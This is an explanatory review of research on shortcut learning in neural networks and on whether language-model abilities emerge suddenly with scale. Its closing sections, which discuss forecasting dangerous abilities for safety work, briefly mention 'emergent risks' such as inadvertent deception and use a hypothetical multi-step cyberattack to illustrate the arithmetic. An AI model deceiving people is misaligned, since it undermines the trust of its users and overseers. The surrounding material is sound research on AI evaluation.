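Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for information that networks carry but don't use. The last layer of a classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations below it. Replacing this layer can change how much each activation counts, but it can't build a complicated new feature. If replacing it alone fixes a network, the layers below must already have carried the information the network needed.

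Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on data that contain the spurious correlation.
2. Throw away the last layer and keep every other weight fixed.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.

In the Waterbirds dataset, the two rare combinations of bird and background account for only 184 and 56 of the 4,795 training images. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the model handles worst, from 74.9% to 92.9%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO, which trains the whole network. Retraining also lowered average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps with typical pictures. On three other benchmarks, it raised worst-group accuracy by between 9 and 41 percentage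 points.

A new last layer is imperfect evidence that the original network had the right feature, because it learns from new examples and might pick out information that the network barely represented. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes this point about probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. A high probe score indicates that the information is available, but doesn't measure how much it shapes the activations.

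Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues avoids this problem because it involves no retraining. They took a network whose training images included no birds against the wrong background and tested it on birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 94%, compared with 38.4% on ordinary test images. The original last layer could evidently use the bird's features when there were no background features to use instead.

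But this network had already been trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds before it was trained on Waterbirds. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on two-part pictures like those Shah and colleagues had used. They varied how often the digit in the top half agreed with the label, then trained a new classifier on the networks' activations to test whether they contained the harder feature in the bottom half.

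When the digit agreed with the label in 99% or 95% of the training pictures, the new classifier recovered the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. With perfect agreement, the original networks scored 0% on pictures whose halves conflicted, as Shah and colleagues would predict. But the new classifier still did well if the bottom half contained another digit or an item of clothing. It fell short of high accuracy only when the agreement was perfect and the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck.

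The two sets of results are therefore compatible, as Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge. Shah and colleagues tested these pictures only with a simple feature that matched every label, and they measured only the networks' outputs. A network can fail to learn the intended feature if a much simpler one predicts every training label. If the simple feature sometimes fails, or is only slightly simpler, the network usually learns both but gives the intended one too little weight. Simple features usually have exceptions in real datasets, so underweighting is probably the more common problem, at least where researchers have looked.

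### Why networks choose the wrong weights

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that a network that has learned two features relies on each according to both how well it predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it, which they call availability. They generated data with two features, one of which predicted the label 90% of the time and the other less often, and made the less predictive feature more available by multiplying its signal. When they made the signal strong enough, networks relied mainly on that feature. They compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data to measure how much more the network relied on the feature than the classifier did. This excess grew with the number of layers and was small in purely linear models.

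In images, larger features can be more available to a network. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and an image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be partly why networks rely on them.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining a network's last layer helps in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Earlier work had reported gains even when the retraining examples were as unbalanced as the original data, which suggested that retraining itself helped. Hill and colleagues first suspected that the gains came from a difference between how a network represents images it has trained on and images it hasn't, but their experiments did not support this. When the retraining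 examples really had the same balance of groups as the training set, retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training. The earlier methods had worked mainly because they balanced the groups indirectly.

This fits McCoy and colleagues' explanation of BERT's failure, that the network has the information but needs examples that make clear which information to use. The remedy therefore covers only the spurious features that someone has thought to balance. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) repeated the Waterbirds result, with a rise from 72.86% to 92.55%, but questioned whether the new last layer had stopped using every unwanted feature. A worst-group score can't show this, because it is calculated from the groups that researchers have labelled.

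### Texture or shape

Disputes about what a network relies on can also come from how researchers measure reliance. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image networks recognise objects by shape, as many researchers then assumed. They made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin, and had people and four networks classify them into 16 categories.

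When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose shape 81% of the time, which showed that the bias was not built into the network's design.

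Kirichenko and colleagues later retrained only the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 on these repainted photographs, and the network's preference for shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. The lower layers must have contained some shape information that the original last layer underweighted. But most of the change that Geirhos and colleagues achieved required retraining the lower layers as well.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected to the conflict test. The elephant skin also carried colour and bits of outline, so choosing "elephant" need not mean choosing texture. It covered the background as well as the cat, so it filled more of the picture. And people answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have steered them towards shape. In an experiment that Hermann and colleagues describe, networks chose the shape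 more often as researchers made the texture behind the object fainter, which supports the objection about the background.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed out fine detail to weaken texture, or removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the altered photographs. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

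| Observer | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid (overall shape) | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid (local shape) | Smoothed (texture) | Greyscale (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet50 with basic training lost far more accuracy when the picture was cut into small pieces than when it lost its texture. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape (the outlines of parts) and that modern training reduces this reliance.

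A conflict test and a suppression test can give different results for the same network because they measure different things. Suppose a network gives a category three points for matching texture and two for matching shape, then chooses the category with the most points. It always classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, by three points to two, and a cat with no texture as a cat, by two points to none. The conflict test would correctly show a total preference for texture, and the suppression test would correctly show that the network can classify images without any texture.

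The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues defined texture as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture filled with bottles counted as a texture. Burgert and colleagues count the outline of each bottle as local shape. They suggest that the reliance on texture found in the original experiment may have been reliance on local shape. Under either definition, the older networks depended more on small-scale detail than people did.

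The suppression test has its own problems. Burgert and colleagues found that shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape information in a picture, while smoothing with almost the same settings as in the experiment left about 52% of the texture. Comparing the 27.6% and 79.5% in the table therefore means comparing a nearly complete removal of shape with a partial removal of texture. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between the pieces, which could lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods leave traces of each cue and add artefacts. Smoothing also reduced the basic ResNet50's accuracy by a fifth but people's by only 2%, so the network may still use texture more than people do.

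Their comparison between kinds of images is less affected by these problems, because it applied the same alterations to the same network design. On five collections of everyday photographs, networks depended most on local shape and performed almost as well without texture or colour. Removing colour caused a large drop in performance on most medical datasets, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended on colour too, and more on texture than the others did, probably because fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns from above. Texture is a reasonable cue for identifying fields, though a poor one for cats. Both groups' experiments indicate that the cue a network relies on depends heavily on its training data.

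### Benchmarks that disagree about the remedy

The choice of benchmark also affects which remedy looks best. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 training methods on standard benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Overall, methods that scored higher on one of these two benchmarks tended to score lower on the other.

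Bell and colleagues proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark. A model trained in the ordinary way must do noticeably worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is nothing to fix. Different methods must get different scores. The benchmark must also agree most with other benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

The last requirement needs a way to measure similarity. For each benchmark they trained one model normally and another that gave more weight to examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the spurious feature. They then calculated

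*K* = log [*P*(correct labels of the worst group | reweighted model) ÷ *P*(correct labels of the worst group | ordinary model)].

A high *K* means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. *K* was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the correlation was apparently not the main difficulty in NICO++. This may explain why last-layer retraining did badly there, since giving existing features new weights can't help much if the network has trouble recognising the objects.

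ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, met none of the requirements. MultiNLI, the inference dataset McCoy and colleagues used to train their models, failed the requirement to agree with similar benchmarks. Bell and colleagues don't blame MultiNLI's creators, who designed it for another purpose.

They advise anyone with a new dataset to calculate its *K* and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest value. In their trials, choosing this way gave the best or tied-for-best result on five of eight datasets. The gains over the next-best way of choosing were about one percentage point or less, so the advice is more useful as a warning against averaging unlike benchmarks than as a way to improve accuracy. Following it also requires group labels, which many real datasets lack.

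### Large language models

Language models have improved on HANS since 2019, but at least some still show the same pattern. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 98.9% when the first sentence implied the second and 42.3% when it didn't. The second score is well above BERT's scores but below the 50% expected from guessing. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found signs of the same shortcut in a different task. Models were usually better at drawing inferences from metaphors when the two sentences shared more words, and did worse on paraphrases with less overlap. The paraphrases may also have been harder for other reasons, such as their length.

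Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, identified a less obvious spurious feature, the grammatical pattern of a question. They trained OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, writing each kind of fact in a single fixed sequence of parts of speech. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern that belonged to another subject. When key words were replaced with their opposites in the usual pattern, accuracy was still 93%. Random words in the same pattern reduced it to 13%, so the model was not relying on grammar alone.

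The model could supply these facts in one pattern but often failed to in another, which looks more like a failure to use knowledge than a lack of it. But Shaib and colleagues had created the correlation themselves, so this experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. So they also tested models as their developers had released them. On a tweet sentiment task, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 fell from 85% to 48% when the pattern came from another task, even though the meaning stayed the same. But Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model, fell only from 84% to 81% in a similar comparison on an inference task.

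Researchers have begun to look for shortcuts in more capable models too. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines 3,528 solutions that eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote for contest problems and frontier science questions, and looks for correct answers reached by a shortcut. Tests like this can show that a model took a shortcut, but not whether it could have solved the problem properly. For an open model, researchers can look for the missing information in its activations, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for image networks. Outsiders can't do this with closed models such as GPT-5.5, so they have to change the question or the instructions and see whether the model then solves the problem soundly.

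## Whether abilities emerge suddenly with scale

As developers add parameters, data and computation, a language model's average loss on new text falls predictably along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Scores on individual tasks don't always follow such a curve. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci call the contrast with the smooth loss "stark" in their 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

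Researchers disagree about what it means when performance jumps suddenly as models get larger. Some think the larger models have an ability that the smaller ones lacked, while others think the jump is a side effect of the scoring. Complexity scientists object to calling either one "emergence", and AI safety researchers want to know whether anyone could have predicted the jump.

### Abilities that smaller models lack

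*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later papers use. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a graph of score against scale, the line stays near chance and then rises steeply. The paper adds that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the flat part of the line.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of examples, from earlier experiments, of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. Many of the experiments used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples before the question and the model gets no further training. Scores rose at very different model sizes. GPT-3 began to manage three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, but Gopher needed 280 billion to beat guessing on TruthfulQA, a test of whether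 models answer questions truthfully.

Performance that stays flat as models grow can still improve at a larger scale. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

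Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability requires a particular model size. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, PaLM did better than random guessing with 62 billion parameters, but the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Better training data may explain the difference.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" considers whether the scoring produced the jumps. A score that counts only perfect answers can hide gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were still close to guessing. But the paper argues that this explanation is incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model picks one option and its answer can't be partly right.

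### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the scoring explanation into a mathematical model and tested it. They start from a scaling law in which the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows:

loss = (*N*/*c*)^α, with *c* positive and α negative.

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. That probability is therefore

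*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α),

which also rises smoothly with *N*. Now suppose an answer has *L* tokens, the scorer accepts it only if all of them are right, and errors are independent. The model's accuracy is then *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. The expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). For a ten-token answer, the two measures look very different:

| Chance that each token is right | Answers that are entirely right | Average number of wrong tokens |
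|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.98 | 82% | 0.2 |

When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the model fixes four of every five errors, but about two thirds of its answers still count as failures. A small further gain, from 0.9 to 0.98, more than doubles the share of correct answers. A small test set makes the jump look even sharper. A model with 0.1% accuracy has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, in which case it would appear to lack the ability completely.

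Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way, which addresses Wei and colleagues' point about classification. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two options, and a model's probability for the correct one rises from 0.45 to 0.55 on every question. Its accuracy jumps from 0% to 100%, but its Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

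Schaeffer and colleagues tested these ideas on four models from the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, then scored the same answers by accuracy and by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. As the models grew, accuracy jumped for the longer answers, while token edit distance improved smoothly. With a larger test set, even the smallest model had above-chance accuracy.

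Schaeffer and colleagues then examined published BIG-Bench results. Of the 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases of emergence that Wei had labelled by hand. When they rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. The 92% figure is harder to interpret, because two metrics that many tasks use would account for many of the jumps even if the choice of metric made no difference.

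In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues created new jumps on purpose. They trained image networks of increasing size to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The same happened with networks that classified handwritten characters when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, nobody had claimed emergent abilities for large vision models, and vision researchers don't use such harsh metrics. The experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

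The same arithmetic fits the addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% fairly well. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, those scores would mean getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. The largest gain was also between two models that differ in size by a factor of 13, with no model in between. These three scores are therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the models themselves.

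### Objections to the scoring explanation

Wei replied in a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. In a similar example from Berti and colleagues, a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724. Only one token is wrong by Schaeffer and colleagues' count, but the answer is off by 7,000.

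This is a reasonable objection to using edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. It doesn't refute the scoring explanation, because a measure that is useless to someone who needs the right answer can still indicate that right answers are coming. Wei accepts this and says that a smooth measure would be very significant if it allowed researchers to predict the exact score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one did. He notes that the loss of a very large model may be predictable from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, while some behaviours are unpredictable even from a model trained with half the computation.

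Wei also disputes that every jump disappears under a smoother measure. When models transliterate from the phonetic alphabet, the loss has a large kink, and measures that give partial credit rise at the same scale as the exact score. Berti and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Du and colleagues, who trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, jumped even under the Brier score, which is a smoother measure.

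Some of the other counterexamples are weaker. One is a jump in French-to-English translation scores on BLEU, which compares short runs of words with a reference translation. BLEU gives partial credit, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that it too can change sharply when the error per token changes slightly.

The mathematical model also can't settle the question alone. It shows that if *p* rises smoothly, a strict metric can make the ability seem to appear suddenly. Scaling laws support the assumption that *p* rises smoothly for average text, but average loss could fall smoothly while the loss on one rare kind of problem drops abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this, saying that some claimed emergent abilities are mirages but explicitly not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

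### Emergence without a jump

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that the shape of the curve of performance against scale is the wrong evidence for emergence. In complexity science, which studies systems with many interacting parts, a property is emergent when the parts have become organised in a way that lets a new, simpler description predict what the system does. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows from bulk quantities such as its mass and pressure, and the details of individual molecules would add almost nothing to the prediction.

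Under this definition, an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence, as Berti and colleagues put it. For example, a computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the final loop, and then work perfectly, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call that sudden improvement emergent.

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that at least some of them should hold:

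- Adding more parts produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system passes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, that leads to a new organisation.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It discovers a small set of basic elements from which it can build descriptions of many inputs.
- What it learns on one task helps it with different tasks.

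Some researchers require stronger evidence of emergence in language models than in water. Water molecules are nearly identical and follow simple rules, so any complex pattern must come from their interactions. Training adjusts every weight in a language model individually to fit an enormous amount of human writing, so an impressive ability may just reflect what that writing contained. These researchers therefore hold that evidence of emergence has to come from inside the network.

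OthelloGPT may be an example of emergence without a larger model or a jump in any score. Researchers trained this network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, but it formed an internal representation of the board without ever being shown one. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete because another study described the representation as a collection of rules of thumb, and because there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

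On this definition, the addition scores alone cannot show whether the ability is emergent. Someone would have to find a mechanism in the 175-billion-parameter model, such as one that adds digits and carries, and show that it predicts, without reference to the individual weights, which sums the model gets right. Wei and colleagues could accept this and still report an emergent ability in their own sense. This part of the dispute is therefore mostly about what the word means, but the choice of definition affects which experiments people run. The stricter definition requires research on internal mechanisms, such as induction heads. Berti and colleagues, who favour it, acknowledge that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested against it.

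### Forecasting a dangerous ability

AI safety researchers mainly worry that a larger model could acquire a dangerous ability without warning. Schaeffer and colleagues give this as a reason their question matters, and Wei and colleagues discuss "emergent risks" such as inadvertent deception and harmful content. On this view, a smooth fall in loss matters only if it helps someone predict the danger.

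Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. By the arithmetic in the table above, a model that completes each step half of the time will complete the whole attack about once in a thousand attempts, so it will probably look harmless to a developer who tests only whole attacks. A later model that completes each step 98% of the time will succeed in 82% of its attempts. The strict metric is the right measure of harm here, since completing only nine steps achieves nothing. But a developer who had also recorded the individual steps would have seen the risk growing.

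Schaeffer and colleagues' account is encouraging for safety. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine (2024) that "the transition is much more predictable than people give it credit for", and Stanford HAI titled a section of its article "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That heading goes well beyond what the experiments showed. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing models' answers on known tasks, and did not forecast the score of a model that had not yet been trained. To predict an ability with their method, a developer has to know which ability to test and which partial successes lead to it. Wei points out that nobody has tested every possible task, so nobody knows the full range of abilities that models already have.

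### The same model trained hundreds of times

Most scaling curves use a single training run for each model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be misleading when runs that differ only in their random seed produce very different results.

Suppose, for example, that every run either succeeds and scores 90% on a task, or fails and scores 5%. The smaller of two models succeeds in 40% of its runs, and the larger succeeds in 60%.

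| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 40% | 60% |
| Score of the typical run | 5% | 90% |
| Mean score of all runs | 39% | 56% |

The typical run improves by 85 points, while the mean improves by 17. Someone who trains each model once has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and might report an emergent ability. Both models succeed or both fail 48% of the time, which would suggest that size makes no difference. In the remaining 16% of cases, the larger model fails and the smaller one succeeds, so the ability seems to disappear with scale. Averaging three runs of each model would help only a little, because the average would still typically vary by about 24 points.

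Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small networks that they trained from scratch. In one task, networks trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained 200 networks of each size, changing only the random seed, and at many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs with an accuracy above 20%, and the mean score of those runs, mostly rose gradually. In a similar counting task with 250 runs per size, one seed gave a scaling curve with a sharp jump and another gave a nearly straight line, with the same data and training settings.

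The researchers first counted only sums that were entirely right, and this strict scoring could have produced the clusters. To check, they also recorded the highest loss on any token of each answer and averaged it over the test set. The runs still formed two clusters on this measure, which has no threshold, so on this task at least, some networks had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and the rest had not.

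Network size also had a real threshold. No network trained on addition generalised at the smallest sizes, and some runs abruptly began to succeed at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. Most runs failed until the networks were larger still, so a developer with one run per size would probably overestimate how large a network must be to learn the task.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead used two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In each model, they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different random replacements for each setting in the main experiment.

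When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero. At 10% they split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored roughly 25% or higher. The larger model reached that level consistently with only 10% MMLU questions. The clusters also appeared in the loss on the answers. A dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak, gave a *p*-value below 0.001 for the smaller model at 10%. The distribution of losses on the training text had only one peak.

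This is good evidence that scoring doesn't create all of the separation, but the models had learned only a modest skill. A score near zero meant that a model didn't produce a valid multiple-choice answer at all, so much of the difference between the clusters was in format rather than knowledge of law or history. The models also started with mostly the same pretrained weights, so the experiment tests how reliably a model relearns an ability after losing part of its network. Independently trained models might vary more or less when they learn the ability for the first time.

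Zhao and colleagues' third experiment fits less neatly with the idea that the mean changes gradually. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, while a simpler but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The question examples in training fitted both rules, but other training sentences contained hints about grammar. When sentences favouring the correct rule made up 10% of these, the mean score jumped from near zero to about 80%. The runs still formed clusters, but the chance of success changed sharply between two neighbouring mixtures of training sentences.

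The results also weaken one of Wei's arguments. He found emergence especially convincing on tasks where scores fall with scale and then suddenly rise. In the counting task, the mean score fell and then rose as the networks became wider because the share of successful runs did the same. The successful runs themselves kept improving throughout. Such a curve can therefore arise without any sudden change in what a successful model can do, though nobody has shown that this explains the results for the large models Wei had in mind.

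Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang pooled results from 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve showed a sharp transition. However, the models came from many developers and had different training data. If jumps occur at different sizes in different runs or model families, the combined curve would look gradual, so this result can't rule out jumps within a family.

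### A threshold that appears in the loss

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a sharp change that doesn't depend on a favourable random seed. They invented biographies for hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and trained language models on a mixture of these biographies and ordinary web text. Because they had written the biographies, they could count how many facts each model had memorised.

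When the share of biographies was fixed, models below a certain size memorised almost nothing, while somewhat larger ones answered more than 60% of the questions. Accuracy also rose sharply when the model's size was fixed and the share of biographies increased. A model with 70 million parameters got 0.8% right when biographies made up 25% of the training text, 7.3% at 30%, 27.5% at 35% and 58.1% at 45%. More training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the model's accuracy stayed near zero even after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

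Changing the metric didn't remove the threshold, since the models' loss on the biographies also changed abruptly. Chance successes and failures in individual runs don't explain it either. Gu and colleagues repeated the 70-million-parameter experiment with three seeds, and the scores at each mixture differed by only about three percentage points. If some runs had failed completely and others had succeeded, the scores would have differed much more. But three runs are few, and the cost of training prevented the researchers from repeating every experiment.

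Their explanation is that a model has limited room and should use it where it lowers the total loss most. Let *M* be the model's capacity in bits, *r* the share of biographies in the training text and *p* the frequency of each fact within the biographies. (This *p* is different from the chance of getting a token right.) A bit spent on the biographies always lowers the total loss by the same amount, *r* · *p*. Web text is different, because a model learns its most useful patterns first. If the loss on web text follows the scaling law *C* + *A* · *M*^(−α), with α now a positive number, then one more bit spent on it lowers the total loss by

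(1 − *r*) · *A* · α · *M*^(−α−1),

which becomes smaller as *M* grows. A small model gains more by spending its whole capacity on web text. The biographies become worth learning only when the model is large enough for this amount to fall below *r* · *p*. Beyond that point the model should spend its extra capacity on biographies until it has memorised them all, and then return to web text.

This theory predicts a sharp bend followed by a steep climb rather than an instant leap, which matches the measured scores. It also predicts where the bend should be. The minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact should be proportional to 1/*M*^(α+1), where *M* is the model's size. Gu and colleagues estimated from the loss on web text that α was about 0.283, so doubling a model's size should reduce the necessary frequency by a factor of 2^1.283, or about 2.4. When they measured the threshold directly,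 the exponent was 1.152, which gives a factor of about 2.2.

Wei and colleagues' definition combines sharpness and unpredictability, which this experiment separates. The models' knowledge of the biographies appeared abruptly, but at a model size that followed a simple law. Small models' scores on the biographies were flat and gave no warning of the jump, but someone who knew the law and the frequency of the facts could have made a good estimate of when it would occur.

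It also shows how average loss could fall smoothly even if individual abilities appear abruptly. The invented facts were about equally hard to learn, so a model crossed the threshold for all of them together. Real text contains many kinds of facts and skills, which occur at different frequencies. If each is learned abruptly but at a different model size, the total loss can still fall smoothly as models grow. Gu and colleagues expect the transitions to be less visible in such varied data. They found similar thresholds in two simple tasks that require some computation, calculating the slope of a line and finding the largest of 30 numbers.

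### How well researchers can forecast abilities

Gu and colleagues tested models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on facts from Wikidata, using the page views of Wikipedia articles as a rough guide to how often each fact occurs in training text. Within each family, larger models generally knew more obscure facts, and the popularity threshold for knowing a fact fell with model size in roughly a power law. This makes it possible to forecast the threshold from a model's size, but the relationship was imprecise across families. When Gu and colleagues used it in reverse to estimate the undisclosed size of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they got 226 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 39 billion to 1.3 trillion.

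Another approach is to forecast abilities from the loss. Du and colleagues found that scores on MMLU and some other tests stayed near chance until a model's training loss fell below a certain value, after which the scores rose. Models of different sizes with the same loss had similar scores. If this held generally, a developer could predict a planned model's loss from a scaling law, then use that loss to predict its abilities. Berti and colleagues list one such method, FLP, in their review of forecasting.

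However, two models with the same loss can have different abilities. In a 2025 study that Berti and colleagues also describe, Elhady and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 2 further to adapt them to other languages such as Basque. One copy was trained only on text in the new language, while the other's training data also included 20% English. Both predicted text in the new language almost equally well, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. The copy trained without English had largely lost the ability to learn from examples in its prompt, although this could not be detected from its loss on text in the new language.

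Wu and Lo tried a third method in 2024, dividing a test's questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, fell and rose again. These movements cancelled out in the total score, which stayed flat and then jumped. Fitting separate curves to the two groups predicted the jump better than fitting one curve to the total. Berti and colleagues caution that the method has mainly been used on multiple-choice tests and relies on existing results to sort the questions.

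Researchers can also look for an ability before it appears in ordinary tests. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues, who trained models directly on a task and found that the ability appeared at a smaller scale than usual. Safety researchers could use this as a warning, because a small model learning a dangerous task after a little extra training suggests that a larger one may learn it without any.

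These methods partly address Wei's challenge by using smoother or more detailed measurements to predict scores that otherwise seem to jump. They have mostly worked on known benchmarks and when the new model was trained similarly to the models used for the forecast, and neither condition holds for a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test.

### What is still unknown about the largest models

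Wei and colleagues were right that flat scores can be a poor guide to the next model's performance, and Gu and colleagues' biographies are a clear example. But "cannot be predicted" was too strong, because a better measurement or a theory of the task can sometimes make a jump predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation works well for arithmetic and many multiple-choice tests, but the thresholds in the loss and the clusters of training runs show that it doesn't explain every jump. Krakauer and colleagues are right that none of these curves reveals how a model performs a task, but developers can't use their definition to predict when a new ability will arrive. The safety researchers' question remains the most practical one, and any forecast that answers it would have to include the chance that a particular training run succeeds.

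Nobody knows how large that chance is for the biggest models. The most direct evidence about seeds comes from small networks and from partly retrained models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues' largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, but they used it only to test the effect of changing the mixture. Developers can't afford to train their largest models hundreds of times, so each published curve is a single draw from an unknown distribution.

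Variation between runs may matter little at that scale. In most of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, success became more common as the models grew, so a very large model may learn most familiar tasks every time. But every model has some tasks at the edge of its abilities, and safety forecasts are about those tasks. If runs split into clusters on them, a developer who tests one model and finds no dangerous ability can't conclude that another model of the same size and design would also lack it.

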